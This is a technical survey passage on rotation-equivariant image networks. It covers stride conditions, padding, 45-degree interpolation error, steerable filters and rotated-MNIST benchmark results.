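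Anyone who wants a network to use orientation can relax equivariance on purpose, as van der Ouderaa, Immer and van der Wilk (2023) do in *Learning Layer-wise Equivariances Automatically using Gradients*. If the image width breaks equivariance instead, the designer can't control how far the network departs from invariance. Edixhoven and colleagues also trained networks on digits rotated by angles clustered around 45 degrees. The exactly equivariant network stayed almost invariant at other angles, while the approximately equivariant ones became markedly worse at angles rare in training.

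### Choosing another size

The simplest remedy is to change the input size until every layer meets the condition. This needs no new layers and almost no extra computation, but the step that changes the size must treat all four orientations alike. Suppose a program pads an image from 224 to 225 pixels wide with a column of zeros on the right, and adds a row at the bottom. If the image is given a quarter turn before padding, the zeros lie along a different edge of the picture. The network then meets the condition, but the system as a whole still fails. Resizing the image symmetrically about its centre avoids this, as does cropping or padding by the same amount on every side.

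The same problem can occur inside a network. Wu and colleagues write that FRED, an earlier aerial detector, achieves strict equivariance by padding even-sized maps with zeros to an odd size, but that padding on one side may misalign features. The problem is more serious if the zeros always go on the same side, because the layer then samples different pixels when the row is reversed, even though the width is odd. A row a b c d becomes a b c d 0, and a stride of 2 keeps a, c and 0. The reversed row becomes d c b a 0, and the layer keeps d, b and 0.

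Wu and colleagues instead insert a convolution with a kernel size of 4, a stride of 1 and one pixel of padding, which turns an even width 2n into 2n − 1. The usual layer with a kernel size of 3 and a stride of 2 then meets the condition and still returns a map of width n, as it would have without the insertion. On DOTA-v1.0, a collection of aerial photographs, this modestly raised the detector's mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, from 78.45 to 79.12. The insertion also increased the number of parameters from 15.3 to 18.1 million, but the extra parameters alone probably do not explain the gain, because the same insertion slightly lowered an ordinary detector's score, from 77.34 to 77.10.

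*Attentive Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* replaced each strided convolution with one of stride 1 followed by max pooling. Pooling over windows of 2 by 2 pixels preserves the guarantee at any even width. But the convolution then computes four times as many values, and Wu and colleagues argue that such pooling loses too much information about small objects.

### Letting the sampling grid follow the image

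Other methods keep the image size and move the sampling grid. The vision transformer in *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer*, by Fu, Xie and colleagues (2026), turns each orientation map back to a standard orientation, downsamples it and turns the result forward again. The corner where sampling starts therefore turns with the map, so the layer is exactly equivariant even at widths that fail the stride condition. With this and other changes, a quarter-turn-equivariant version of Swin-T, a widely used transformer, scored 82.07 percent on ImageNet, against 80.99 for the original. Exact equivariance evidently need not reduce accuracy on upright images compared with an ordinary network, although this comparison does not include an approximately equivariant network.

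*Group Equivariant Subsampling* (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduces a layer whose sampling grid depends on the content of the image. The layer finds the position with the largest activation and keeps every position a multiple of the stride away from it in each direction. Take a 4 by 4 image with the values 0 to 15, numbered row by row, and a stride of 2. The largest value is in the bottom right corner, so the layer keeps the rows 5 7 and 13 15. After a clockwise quarter turn, the largest value is in the bottom left corner, and the layer keeps the rows 13 5 and 15 7, which is the first result turned clockwise. A fixed grid starting at the top left corner would have kept 0, 2, 8 and 10 from the original and 12, 4, 14 and 6 from the turned image.

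This method also restores equivariance to one-pixel shifts, which choosing a better image size cannot do. The simple rule works only when there is a single largest activation, and Xu and colleagues give a more complicated rule for ties. They tested the layers in autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct images, and left classification to future work. As with canonicalization, a tiny change to the image can make the layer switch to a different grid.

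A related method, adaptive polyphase sampling, splits a map into its interleaved grids (four for a stride of 2) and keeps one, typically the one with the most energy. Chaman and Dokmanić introduced it in 2021. *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels* (2026) describes their original version, and *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) extends it to complex-valued networks. The guarantee covers shifts, but a quarter turn of a map of even width only reorders the four grids, so the same rule should also work for quarter turns if it sums the energy over all orientation maps.

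### Blurring before skipping

Anti-aliased downsampling blurs a feature map before skipping positions. Blurring makes neighbouring values more alike, so it matters less which of them the layer keeps. *Group Downsampling with Equivariant Anti-aliasing* (Rahman and Yeh, 2025) extends this idea to orientations, for example when a network goes from 24 orientations to 12. On CIFAR-10, its anti-aliasing filter lowered the equivariance error from 0.398 to 0.336 when the layer kept every second orientation, and from 0.625 to 0.439 when it kept every fourth.

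These errors cover rotations by many angles, so some of the remaining error has causes other than downsampling. Even so, blurring cannot give an exact guarantee, because neighbouring values become identical only when the blur removes all detail. Rahman and Yeh also combined their filter with the grid selection of Xu and colleagues. On rotated digits, the filter again reduced the error, from 0.055 to 0.047 at the lowest sampling rate they tried. Blurring is useful where a smaller average error is enough, but a proof of invariance needs one of the exact methods. If the network cannot be changed, feature averaging still works at any width.

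### Checking a network layer by layer

1. List every layer with a stride above 1, including those in shortcut connections, and note its kernel size k, stride s and padding p. Check that the padding is the same on all sides.
2. Start from the image size that the deployed system uses. At each listed layer, compute (i + 2p − k) mod s for both height and width. Any remainder other than 0 breaks the guarantee. The next map has a width of (i + 2p − k)/s + 1, rounded down. In the standard ResNet-18, the maps entering the strided layers are 224, 112, 56, 28 and 14 pixels wide, and all of these layers fail. Starting from 225 gives 225, 113, 57, 29 and 15, and all of them pass.
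3. Check that the steps before the network, such as cropping, padding and resizing, give the same result whether the turn comes before or after them.
4. Feed the network random noise and a quarter turn of the same noise, made by rearranging the array. Use random weights, because trained weights can hide an error. Compare f(Tx) with T'f(x) after every layer, and repeat with mirror images for a p4m network. The first layer with a clear difference is the one to repair.
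5. If a difference is small enough to be rounding, repeat the test in 64-bit arithmetic. A rounding error shrinks by a factor of hundreds of millions, while an error from misplaced windows stays the same.
6. Repeat the whole check for every image size the system accepts, since a network that passes at one width can fail at the next.

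## Rotating a pixel image by 45 degrees

A quarter turn moves pixel values without changing them. A 45-degree turn sends almost every pixel centre to a point between pixels, so software has to interpolate new values, which loses some detail. As a result, two 45-degree turns do not equal one quarter turn. The operation is therefore not a group action, so the proof of exact equivariance does not cover it, whatever the network or image width.

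### Looking up each new pixel

Software rotates an image by working backwards from the output. For each output pixel, it undoes the rotation to find the matching position in the input image, and reads the image there. If it instead moved every input pixel forward and wrote its value at the nearest grid position, some output pixels would receive two values and others none.

That position usually lies between four pixels. Bilinear interpolation, a standard method, takes a weighted average of them. Let the position be (i + a, j + b), where i and j are whole numbers and a and b are fractions between 0 and 1. The interpolated value is

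x̃(i + a, j + b) = (1 − a)(1 − b) x(i, j) + a(1 − b) x(i + 1, j) + (1 − a)b x(i, j + 1) + ab x(i + 1, j + 1).

The weights add up to 1, and closer pixels count for more. With coordinates (u, v) measured from the centre of the image, the complete counterclockwise rotation is

(R_θ x)(u, v) = x̃(u cos θ + v sin θ, −u sin θ + v cos θ).

Near the edge, some of the four pixels may lie outside the image, so the software has to fill in values for them. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) uses this lookup and sets the missing pixels to 0 (black). The examples below do the same.

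### Two turns of one bright pixel

In this example, a 5 by 5 pixel image is black except for a value of 1 at (1, 0), just right of the centre. The sine and cosine of 45 degrees are both 0.7071, so output pixel (u, v) samples the input at (0.7071(u + v), 0.7071(v − u)). Only three output pixels sample the input close enough to the bright pixel to pick up any of its value.

| Output pixel | Position read | Weight of the bright pixel | Value after one turn |
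|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.7071, −0.7071) | 0.7071 × 0.2929 | 0.2071 |
| (0, 1) | (0.7071, 0.7071) | 0.7071 × 0.2929 | 0.2071 |
| (1, 1) | (1.4142, 0) | 0.5858 × 1 | 0.5858 |

The second turn uses values from this new image. In each product below, the weight comes first and the value second.

| Output pixel | Position read | Calculation | Value after two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0.7071, 0.7071) | 0.2071 × 0.2071 + 0.2071 × 0.2071 + 0.5 × 0.5858 | 0.3787 |
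| (0, 2) | (1.4142, 1.4142) | 0.3431 × 0.5858 | 0.2010 |
| (1, 1) | (1.4142, 0) | 0.5858 × 0.2071 | 0.1213 |
| (−1, 1) | (0, 1.4142) | 0.5858 × 0.2071 | 0.1213 |
| (1, 0) | (0.7071, −0.7071) | 0.2071 × 0.2071 | 0.0429 |
| (−1, 0) | (−0.7071, 0.7071) | 0.2071 × 0.2071 | 0.0429 |

A single 90-degree turn puts the value 1 at (0, 1) and leaves every other pixel black. Two 45-degree turns leave about 0.38 there and spread the rest over five other pixels. The total brightness also falls, from 1 to 0.91.

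The difference between the two results is the composition error:

R_β R_γ x − R_(β+γ) x.

For a group action, the difference between rotating an image in two steps and rotating it once by the total angle is zero for every image and every pair of angles. In the example, the difference is −0.62 at (0, 1) and positive at the five other pixels. Its length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is 0.68, while the original image has length 1. Fischer and colleagues base their rotation certificates on a bound on this length.

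Rotating back does not restore the original image either. If the second rotation is clockwise, the value at pixel (1, 0) is taken from the once-rotated image at (0.7071, 0.7071) and is again 0.38 instead of 1.

A lone bright pixel is hard to rotate accurately. But bilinear interpolation exactly reproduces brightness that changes at a constant rate, so a smooth ramp can be rotated any number of times without error, except near the edges. A photograph falls between these extremes, losing almost nothing in clear sky and a lot in hair or fine print.

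*A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* (2025) bounds the worst-case resampling error for a general class of interpolation methods. Resampling an image under a transformation g and then reading it between pixels can differ from reading the original directly by at most a number Δ(g), which depends on the transformation, times the sum of all absolute pixel values. Δ(g) is zero for whole-pixel shifts and quarter turns. For a 45-degree turn with bilinear interpolation, the bright-pixel example implies that Δ(g) is at least 0.62. For a 28 by 28 pixel image with an average brightness of 0.1, this makes the bound at least 48, although pixel values only range from 0 to 1. The bound is therefore much less useful for estimating the damage to a photograph than for identifying which transformations are exact.

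Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest pixel instead of averaging, but it has its own composition error. In the example, the first turn moves the bright pixel to (1, 1) at full value, and the second turn copies it to both (0, 1) and (0, 2). A bright pixel that starts at (2, 0) disappears in the first turn, because it is not the closest pixel to any of the points sampled for the output.

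### Exact invariance would make a classifier useless

One might still hope to build a network that is exactly invariant to R_45 itself, blur included. Repeating the turn shows why this fails.

After many turns, each pixel value is a weighted average of original pixels and black fill, and every turn spreads the weights farther out. Bilinear interpolation replaces a position with the four pixels around it. Their weighted average squared distance from the centre exceeds the position's by a(1 − a) + b(1 − b), where a and b are the position's horizontal and vertical offsets, in pixels, from one of the four. In an image of even width, such as 28, 32 or 224 pixels, a 45-degree turn never reads exactly at a pixel centre, so this increase is always positive. Because the image is finite, all the weight eventually falls outside it and the picture fades to black.

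Suppose a classifier's label never changes under R_45, for any input. An image then has the same label after any number of turns, and with an even width, enough turns make it nearly black. If the classifier's scores are continuous and it labels a black image with a positive margin, it gives nearly black images that same label, so every image must have the label of a black image. With an odd width, the central pixel keeps its value, so the label could depend on that one pixel, which is hardly more useful than a constant label.

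Quarter turns avoid the problem because four of them restore the original image. A useful guarantee for 45-degree rotations has to be either approximate or restricted to particular images and a limited set of turns.

### Which grids can turn onto themselves

A rotation needs no interpolation if it maps the pixel grid onto itself. On a square grid, only multiples of 90 degrees can do this, whatever the centre of rotation, because any other angle turns the step from one pixel to the next, (1, 0), into one with fractional coordinates.

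At some other angles, a few pixels land on grid points. For example, a rotation of about 36.9 degrees sends (5, 0) to (4, 3), but it sends (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), which is between grid points.

Changing the shape of the grid adds only a few angles. A planar grid consists of all whole-number combinations of two steps in different directions. A rotation that maps the grid onto itself sends each step to another such combination, so its matrix, written in terms of the two steps, has whole-number entries. The diagonal entries therefore add up to a whole number. That sum does not depend on the choice of steps, and for a rotation by θ it equals 2 cos θ. It can only be 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2, which gives angles of 0, 60, 90, 120 and 180 degrees.

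A rotation that maps a planar grid onto itself can only have order 1, 2, 3, 4 or 6, where the order is the number of repetitions that bring every point back to its start. This is the crystallographic restriction theorem. A hexagonal grid, in which every point has six nearest neighbours, allows 60-degree turns but not quarter turns. No planar grid allows 45-degree turns, because 2 cos 45° is about 1.41, which is not an integer. Networks built for eight or sixteen orientations must therefore approximate somewhere.

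### Blur, corners, fill and padding

Besides blurring the image through interpolation, a 45-degree rotation pushes the corners of a square image, about 17 percent of its area, out of the frame and leaves an equal area of the frame empty. Software fills the empty area with invented values, usually black. A second rotation cannot recover the lost corners, so their loss adds to the composition error.

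The black triangles also show that the image has been rotated. Edixhoven and colleagues found that such corner artefacts lower accuracy beyond any effect of the rotation itself. To measure the effect of rotation alone, they set every pixel outside the largest inscribed circle to zero during both training and testing.

Padding causes a less visible problem. Convolutional layers usually surround their input with a border of zeros, and a network can use these zeros to detect how far a feature is from the edge. Edixhoven and colleagues cite earlier evidence that convolutional networks can learn absolute position. A square border with equal padding on all sides lines up with itself after a quarter turn but not after a 45-degree turn, so rotating the picture by 45 degrees inside a fixed border changes the surroundings of features near the edge.

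| Source of loss | At a quarter turn | At 45 degrees with a circular crop |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation blur | None | Remains |
| Cropped corners | None | None, since the crop removes the corners beforehand |
| Invented fill values | None | None except at the rim, since fill and surroundings are both black |
| Padding | Turns onto itself | Partly remains |

In the first layer, the zero padding matches the zeros outside the circle. But that layer may add a bias, which makes the blank area nonzero. The next layer then pads with zeros again, so the square border reappears inside the network. The crop also removes about 21 percent of every picture, including upright ones.

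Fischer and colleagues use a circular mask for the same reason. They also blur the image slightly before classification, which reduces the fine-grained part of the interpolation error but discards some detail.

Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, avoids black borders by cropping the rotated picture to the largest upright rectangle that fits inside it. For a square picture rotated by 45 degrees, this rectangle covers half the area. Resizing it to the network's input size makes objects appear about 1.4 times as large as in the unrotated picture. This crop suits Woehrer's task of estimating the angle, but in a test of invariance it would mix rotation with a change of scale.

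### When rotation loses nothing

Rotation need not cause any of this loss. An image can be described as a sum of waves with different directions and spacings, and it is band-limited if it contains no waves at or above some cut-off frequency. *Multi-Frame Super-Resolution Reconstruction with Applications to Medical Imaging* (2018) states the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, under which evenly spaced samples completely determine a band-limited signal if the sampling rate is at least twice the cut-off frequency. With one sample per pixel, this requires every wave to be more than two pixels long.

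As *Multiresolution Search of the Rigid Motion Space for Intensity Based Registration* (2015) explains, sinc interpolation then recovers the continuous image:

F(s, t) = Σ x(i, j) sinc(s − i) sinc(t − j), with sinc(z) = sin(πz)/(πz) and sinc(0) = 1.

The sum runs over all pixels. Suppose the image covers the whole plane and all its waves, whatever their direction, are longer than two pixels. Rotation changes a wave's direction but not its length, so the rotated image meets the same condition. One can therefore sample it at the pixel centres, recover it exactly and rotate it again. Sampling between the turns introduces no error, so two 45-degree turns equal one quarter turn.

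The words "in every direction" matter because a square grid can hold finer waves along its diagonals than along its rows. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), a paper on networks that generate images, explains how this affects a 45-degree turn. The turn makes the finest diagonal waves horizontal or vertical, and the grid cannot represent waves that fine in those directions, so a filter has to remove them. The rotated image also lacks the finest diagonal waves, because the original had no equally fine horizontal or vertical ones to supply them. The remaining frequencies form an eight-sided region that covers about 83 percent of the original square of frequencies. Even with ideal filters on an unbounded grid, the bright pixel from the example would therefore come back at 0.83 after two turns.

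Finite photographs do not meet the conditions. An image that is zero outside its frame cannot be band-limited unless it is zero everywhere, and the sinc formula needs pixels that the photograph does not contain. *Multiresolution Search* notes that accurate sinc interpolation needs a large neighbourhood of pixels around every point, and that the recovered image can be nonzero beyond the original boundary. Stored pixel values are also rounded, typically to 256 levels.

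Real scenes also contain edges and textures finer than the pixel spacing. When a camera samples them, they appear as false, coarser patterns, an effect called aliasing. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) identifies aliasing as a cause of lost equivariance to continuous shifts and rotations, and notes that many common operations in convolutional networks also cause it. Even a perfect rotation of the input would therefore not guarantee that the network's internal maps rotate perfectly.

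Better interpolation still helps a great deal. *Compression, Restoration, Re-sampling, Compressive Sensing* (2014) tested several methods by rotating images repeatedly in 18-degree steps, through three full circles for bilinear interpolation and fifty for a more elaborate spline method. Unlike the other methods, a finite version of sinc interpolation added no appreciable distortion. This is good evidence that the choice of method matters, but a guarantee for all images would need a bound on the remaining error.

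### Measuring the damage without a network

When a network responds differently to a rotated image, the cause may be the network itself or damage to the image from the rotation. In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) separated the two by applying their measure to raw pixels, without a network.

Schlesinger and colleagues use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities within a set of images before and after rotation. For 128 MNIST digits, one subtracts the average image from each digit, then multiplies every pair of digits pixel by pixel and adds up the products. This gives a 128 by 128 table of similarities, and the rotated digits give a second one. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as lists of numbers, so it is 1 when they are proportional. They report 1 − CKA, which is zero for a perfect match.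 A quarter turn only reorders the pixels, so the similarities stay the same and the result is exactly zero.

The table gives their values on a grid of 29 by 29 pixels. The last column shows the measure for the output of one convolutional layer with sixteen built-in orientations (C16).

| Angle (and its repeats every 90 degrees) | Raw pixels | One C16 layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 |
| 22.5° | 0.00011 | 0.00032 |
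| 45° | 0.00013 | 0.00054 |
| 67.5° | 0.00011 | 0.00026 |

Across all angles, the networks' peak errors ranged from 0.04 with sixteen orientations to 0.51 with one (C1), roughly 300 to 4,000 times the values for raw pixels. Schlesinger and colleagues conclude that the peaks reflect the networks' symmetry rather than damage to the input. The size of the gap makes this convincing, although a deep network could magnify the damage more than the single layer did.

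Rotation can change the pixels substantially even when the value is 0.0001. If rotation halved the contrast of every image, all the similarities would fall to a quarter, but the tables would stay proportional and CKA would still be 1. Schlesinger and colleagues demonstrate this weakness themselves. For a turn of 114.6 degrees, a network's features differed from the correctly transformed ones by 13 percent of the features' size, yet CKA was 0.9994.

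Zaheer, Holston and Park (2026), in *REViT*, also compared features directly, in transformers built for four or eight orientations. On rotated MNIST, the average error after the first layer was exactly 0 with four orientations and 0.0013 with eight. The eight-orientation figure averages over seven turns, three of which are quarter turns, and its reported spread is consistent with no error for the quarter turns and about 0.0022 for each of the other four. By the last block before classification, this average had grown to 0.019, but the label still stayed the same in 99.4 percent of cases.

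Rotation does less damage when the same scene is spread over more pixels. On a grid of 57 by 57 pixels, Schlesinger and colleagues measured a raw-pixel error of zero to five decimal places. Sarkar (2026), in *Noise Stability and Rotational Equivariance of Image-Induced Hamiltonian Spectra*, analysed a method that outlines objects without a neural network and would be exactly equivariant on continuous images. On a pixel grid, Sarkar's error bound shrinks in proportion to the pixel spacing. In tests on fifteen patches of 48 by 48 pixels, the outlined regions agreed exactly after a quarter turn, but near 45 degrees their overlap was only about 74 percent of their combined area. More pixels do not help with detail that is always one pixel wide. The lone bright pixel loses 62 percent of its value in two turns, however large the image is.

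### Turning the camera

Rotating a stored image is different from turning the camera. *An Algorithm for Precise Aperture Photometry of Critically Sampled Images* (2013) describes how a telescope's optics deliver a continuous image and its detector records one value per pixel, the average over a small area. Turning the camera rotates the scene relative to the detector before this averaging, so the result has no interpolation blur and its corners show real parts of the scene.

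A photograph taken with the camera turned 45 degrees differs from a perfect rotation of the original photograph. Each square pixel now averages over a diamond-shaped area of the scene, and detail finer than the pixels aliases differently. A certificate for R_45 therefore does not automatically cover photographs from a camera mounted at an angle. However, an ideal camera turned 90 degrees exactly about the centre of its detector would record the same values in new positions.

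JPEG compression adds another difference. It works in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and leaves a faint grid in the image. When software rotates a stored photograph, the grid turns with the picture. When the camera itself is turned, the grid stays aligned with the frame, because the camera compresses the image after capturing it. Woehrer found that some networks trained to estimate rotation angles used this grid, which reveals the angle up to a multiple of 90 degrees, whatever the photograph shows. On COCO, a large collection of photographs, networks that chose among 360 one-degree classes learned this shortcut, while those that predicted the angle as a continuous quantity largely did not.

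A robustness test on rotated files may therefore measure the network's response to the compression grid as well as to the rotation. Woehrer suppressed the trace by re-saving every training image as a JPEG after rotating it, which adds a new grid aligned with the frame, and by choosing the interpolation method at random.

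## Steerable filters and the rotated-digit benchmark

Software can rotate a filter exactly by any angle if a formula defines the filter at every point of the plane, whereas rotating a stored image by 45 degrees loses information. Networks with such filters can be equivariant to rotations by eight, sixteen or all angles. This equivariance is exact in the continuous plane, but on a pixel grid it is exact only for quarter turns and approximate for other angles.

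### Turning a filter by changing a phase

Let r be a point's distance from the centre of the filter and φ its angle. The basic steerable filter is a radial profile h(r) multiplied by a wave that runs around the centre:

w(r, φ) = h(r) e^(imφ), with e^(imφ) = cos mφ + i sin mφ.

The whole number m is the angular frequency, the number of times the wave repeats in one trip around the centre. With m = 0, the filter consists of plain rings. With m = 1, one side is positive and the opposite side is negative, so the filter responds to edges. A program stores the complex filter as two real ones, h(r) cos mφ and h(r) sin mφ.

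To turn the filter counterclockwise by θ, one reads it at the angle φ − θ:

w(r, φ − θ) = h(r) e^(im(φ − θ)) = e^(−imθ) w(r, φ).

The turned filter is the original multiplied by a phase, a complex number of length 1. For the real edge filter, this becomes

h(r) cos(φ − θ) = cos θ · h(r) cos φ + sin θ · h(r) sin φ.

A weighted sum of two fixed filters therefore gives an edge detector at any angle. At 45 degrees both weights are about 0.71, and at 10 degrees they are 0.98 and 0.17. Sums of waves with different frequencies and profiles can approximate a filter of any shape, and rotating the filter shifts each wave's phase by its own amount. With frequencies up to M, each radial profile needs 2M + 1 real basis filters.

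If the image rotates by an angle θ instead, the filter's response at the centre of rotation is multiplied by e^(imθ). Its magnitude stays the same and measures how strongly the pattern is present, while its phase gives the pattern's direction.

### Which filters a layer can use

In later layers, the input already has phases of its own. Suppose that turning the picture by θ moves the values of an input map z to new positions and multiplies them by e^(imθ). The output y should behave in the same way with a frequency n. For the original picture, the layer computes

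y(q) = ∫ w(s) z(q + s) ds,

where q is a position in the map and s runs over the points of the filter. Let A be the rotation of the plane by θ. For the turned picture, the layer computes

∫ w(s) e^(imθ) z(A⁻¹q + A⁻¹s) ds = e^(imθ) ∫ w(At) z(A⁻¹q + t) dt.

The second form substitutes s = At, which is valid because rotation preserves area. Equivariance requires this to equal e^(inθ) y(A⁻¹q) for every possible z, so the filter must satisfy

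w(At) = e^(i(n − m)θ) w(t), for every angle θ and every point t.

In polar coordinates, this condition determines the filter's value at any angle from its value at angle 0 on the same ring. The only solutions are

w(r, φ) = h(r) e^(i(n − m)φ).

Equivariance therefore fixes how the filter varies with angle and leaves the network to learn the radial profile. For example, a layer that turns frequency 1 into frequency 3 needs a filter of frequency 2.

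Weiler and Cesa (2019), in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*, solved the general form of this constraint for every group G of rotations and reflections about a point:

w(gs) = ρ_out(g) w(s) ρ_in(g⁻¹), for every g in G and every point s.

Here w(s) is a matrix connecting the input channels to the output channels. The matrices ρ_in(g) and ρ_out(g) describe how g mixes the channels at a single position. For the brightness of an image, ρ is 1. For a map of frequency m, it is multiplication by e^(imθ). For the four orientation maps of a p4 network, it is the matrix that moves each map one place along the cycle. The quarter-turn filters of Cohen and Welling are therefore a special case.

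Weiler and Cesa split ρ_in and ρ_out into their smallest independent blocks, solve the constraint for each pair of blocks, and combine the solutions. If a program treats a complex number as a pair of real numbers, the constraint also allows filters of frequency n + m. In their experiments, networks without these additional filters did consistently worse.

### Sampling orientations or storing frequencies

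A C_N network stores N numbers for each feature and position, one for each of N equally spaced orientations. As in a p4 network, rotating the picture by 360/N degrees rotates the maps and shifts them one place along the cycle of orientations, and the network can use any pointwise nonlinearity.

Such a network needs each filter at only N angles, so the filter doesn't have to consist of waves around a centre. In *Rotation Equivariant Arbitrary-scale Image Super-Resolution*, Xie, Fu and colleagues (2025) use cubic interpolation to define the filter between its stored entries. They argue that wave-based formulas add fluctuations that the true filter does not have.

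An SO(2) network instead stores one complex number for each angular frequency up to some limit M. Rotation by any angle θ multiplies the number for frequency m by e^(imθ), so the design covers all angles. But it rules out ordinary nonlinearities. Suppose the network replaces negative real and imaginary parts with zero. A frequency-1 feature with value 1 stays the same, but after a half turn its value is −1, which becomes 0, so the feature disappears.

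The nonlinearity must therefore change only the length of the complex number and keep its phase. A norm-ReLU subtracts a learned threshold from the length and replaces a negative result with zero. A gated nonlinearity multiplies the number by a factor between 0 and 1, which the network computes from a feature of frequency 0. To make the answer invariant, the last step uses only lengths or features of frequency 0.

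| | C_N network | SO(2) network |
|---|---|---|
| Stored for each feature | Responses at N orientations | Angular frequencies up to M |
| Allowed nonlinearities | Any pointwise function | Functions of the length that keep the phase |
| Exact in the continuous plane | N rotations | All rotations |
| Exact on a square pixel grid | Only the quarter turns among the N rotations | Only quarter turns |

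On pixels, a C8 or C12 network is therefore exactly equivariant to rotations by any multiple of 90°, while a C6 network is exactly equivariant only to the 180° rotation, since 90 is not a multiple of 60. The stride condition on image width still applies.

### What goes wrong when filters meet pixels

Besides the interpolation loss in the rotated input, the network adds errors of its own. One source is that a program evaluates the filter only at pixel centres and replaces the integral with a sum over pixels. For the equivariance proof to work, this sum must stay the same when the image and the filter turn together:

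Σ (T_g x)(p) (T_g w)(p) = Σ x(p) w(p).

In *Learning to Convolve*, Diaconu and Worrall (2019) identified this condition and pointed out that the usual ways of rotating filters by arbitrary angles violate it.

The lone bright pixel at (1, 0) gives a simple example. Let the filter be h(r) cos φ, with h = 1 at distance 1 and h = 0.5 at distance 1.41. Its response to the original image is 1. A 45-degree turn spreads the bright pixel over (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with values of 0.2071, 0.2071 and 0.5858. The turned filter, h(r) cos(φ − 45°), has the values 0.7071, 0.7071 and 0.5 there. The new response is

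0.2071 × 0.7071 + 0.2071 × 0.7071 + 0.5858 × 0.5 = 0.59.

In the continuous plane, the value would still be 1. The formula rotated the filter exactly, but the sum over pixels still changed. The loss is much smaller for smoother images.

Small filters can also represent only a few angular frequencies. In a 3 by 3 filter, the eight outer pixels lie at multiples of 45 degrees, where e^(6iφ) and e^(−2iφ) are equal, so a filter meant to have frequency 6 is also a filter of frequency −2. For a 22.5-degree turn, frequency 6 gives a phase of 135 degrees and frequency −2 gives −45 degrees, so the two phase factors have opposite signs. To prevent this aliasing, Weiler and Cesa discard frequencies that are too high for the circumference of a ring. This removes the worst errors, but equivariance remains approximate because the pixels of a ring are unevenly spaced and lie at different distances from the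 centre.

### Angles between the orientations

A C8 network does not guarantee exact equivariance to a 22.5-degree rotation, even in the continuous plane, because the orientation maps would have to shift by half a position along the cycle. How much this matters depends on the nonlinearity.

Suppose a pattern points in direction θ, and the orientation map for angle θ_k responds with cos(θ − θ_k). The network replaces negative responses with zero and then pools over the N orientations. The table compares the pooled results for a pattern aligned with one of the orientations and a pattern halfway between two of them. The results would be equal if the invariance were exact.

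| N | Average, lined up | Average, halfway | Maximum, lined up | Maximum, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.354 | 1 | 0.707 |
| 8 | 0.302 | 0.327 | 1 | 0.924 |
| 12 | 0.311 | 0.322 | 1 | 0.966 |
| 16 | 0.314 | 0.320 | 1 | 0.981 |

Without the nonlinearity, the average would be zero for every direction, so sampling the orientations causes no error by itself. The error arises when the network cuts off the negative half of the wave, which adds frequencies 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. At N evenly spaced samples, a wave of frequency N has the same values as a constant, so the frequency-N part adds to the average and makes it vary as the pattern turns. This error shrinks quickly as N grows because the higher frequencies in a clipped wave are weak. A feature that varies twice as fast with angle needs twice as many orientations for the same accuracy.

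Nonlinearities also cause aliasing between pixels. Replacing negative values with zero creates a crease wherever a feature map crosses zero, and the crease contains detail too fine for the pixel grid to represent. The resulting aliasing differs between an image and its rotated copy. SO(2) networks avoid aliasing between orientations because their nonlinearities change only the lengths of feature vectors, but they still have aliasing between pixels.

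*Learning without relearning physical symmetry* (Williamson, Jeffrey and Whiteway, 2026) presents a network for maps of the whole sky, with convolutions on the sphere that steer their filters by a phase. These convolutions are exactly equivariant if the input has no detail above a certain frequency and the network samples more than 2M orientations. Yet the full trained network's predictions changed by 1.39 percent on average when the sky map was rotated. Williamson and colleagues think the nonlinearities are the likely cause, because they create detail above the permitted frequency. Using fewer orientations increased the error, and restricting the frequencies reduced it to 10⁻⁴. The same mechanism applies to flat photographs, though these figures do not carry over.

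### The rotated-digit results of 2019

Weiler and Cesa compared 57 network designs on rotated MNIST, with 12,000 digits for training and 50,000 for testing. All the networks had about the same number of parameters and trained on additional rotated copies. The table gives the average test error over at least six training runs, with the standard deviation between runs in the last column.

| Network | Test error (percent) | Spread |
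|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.87 | 0.09 |
| C2 | 1.32 | 0.02 |
| C4 | 1.02 | 0.03 |
| C8 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| C12 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| C16 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| C20 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| SO(2), norm-ReLU | 1.38 | 0.09 |
| SO(2), best gated version | 1.01 | 0.03 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few orientations. Going from four to eight prevents another 90 errors on the 50,000 test digits, while going from eight to sixteen prevents 10, which is no more than the difference between training runs. The rest of the design also matters, since the C4 network had less than half the error of Cohen and Welling's p4 network, which uses the same four rotations.

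Weiler and Cesa report that the gain levels off at 8 to 12 orientations but do not test why. Part of the reason is probably that the errors at angles between the orientations shrink quickly as orientations are added. In the pooling example, the average varies by about a third of its value with four orientations but by only 2 percent with sixteen. Small filters also cannot represent much finer angular detail. In addition, the networks learned the intermediate angles from rotated training copies, and some of the remaining mistakes must be on digits that are hard to read at any angle.

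The SO(2) networks cover all angles in theory, but the best one was only as accurate as C4. This is probably because N orientation maps can represent any pattern of responses over the N orientations and work with ordinary nonlinearities, while SO(2) networks are more restricted in both the responses they can represent and the nonlinearities they can use. The choice of nonlinearity accounted for most of the difference between SO(2) versions. A network whose filters were limited to plain rings, and which therefore discarded orientation in every layer, misclassified 5.21 percent of the digits, nearly twice as many as the conventional network.

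### Why a low test error is not a guarantee

The benchmark includes each test digit at only one random angle. A network with a test error of 0.8 percent might classify a digit correctly at that angle but incorrectly if it were rotated ten degrees further. The test would only reveal this if many digits happened to appear at angles where the network fails.

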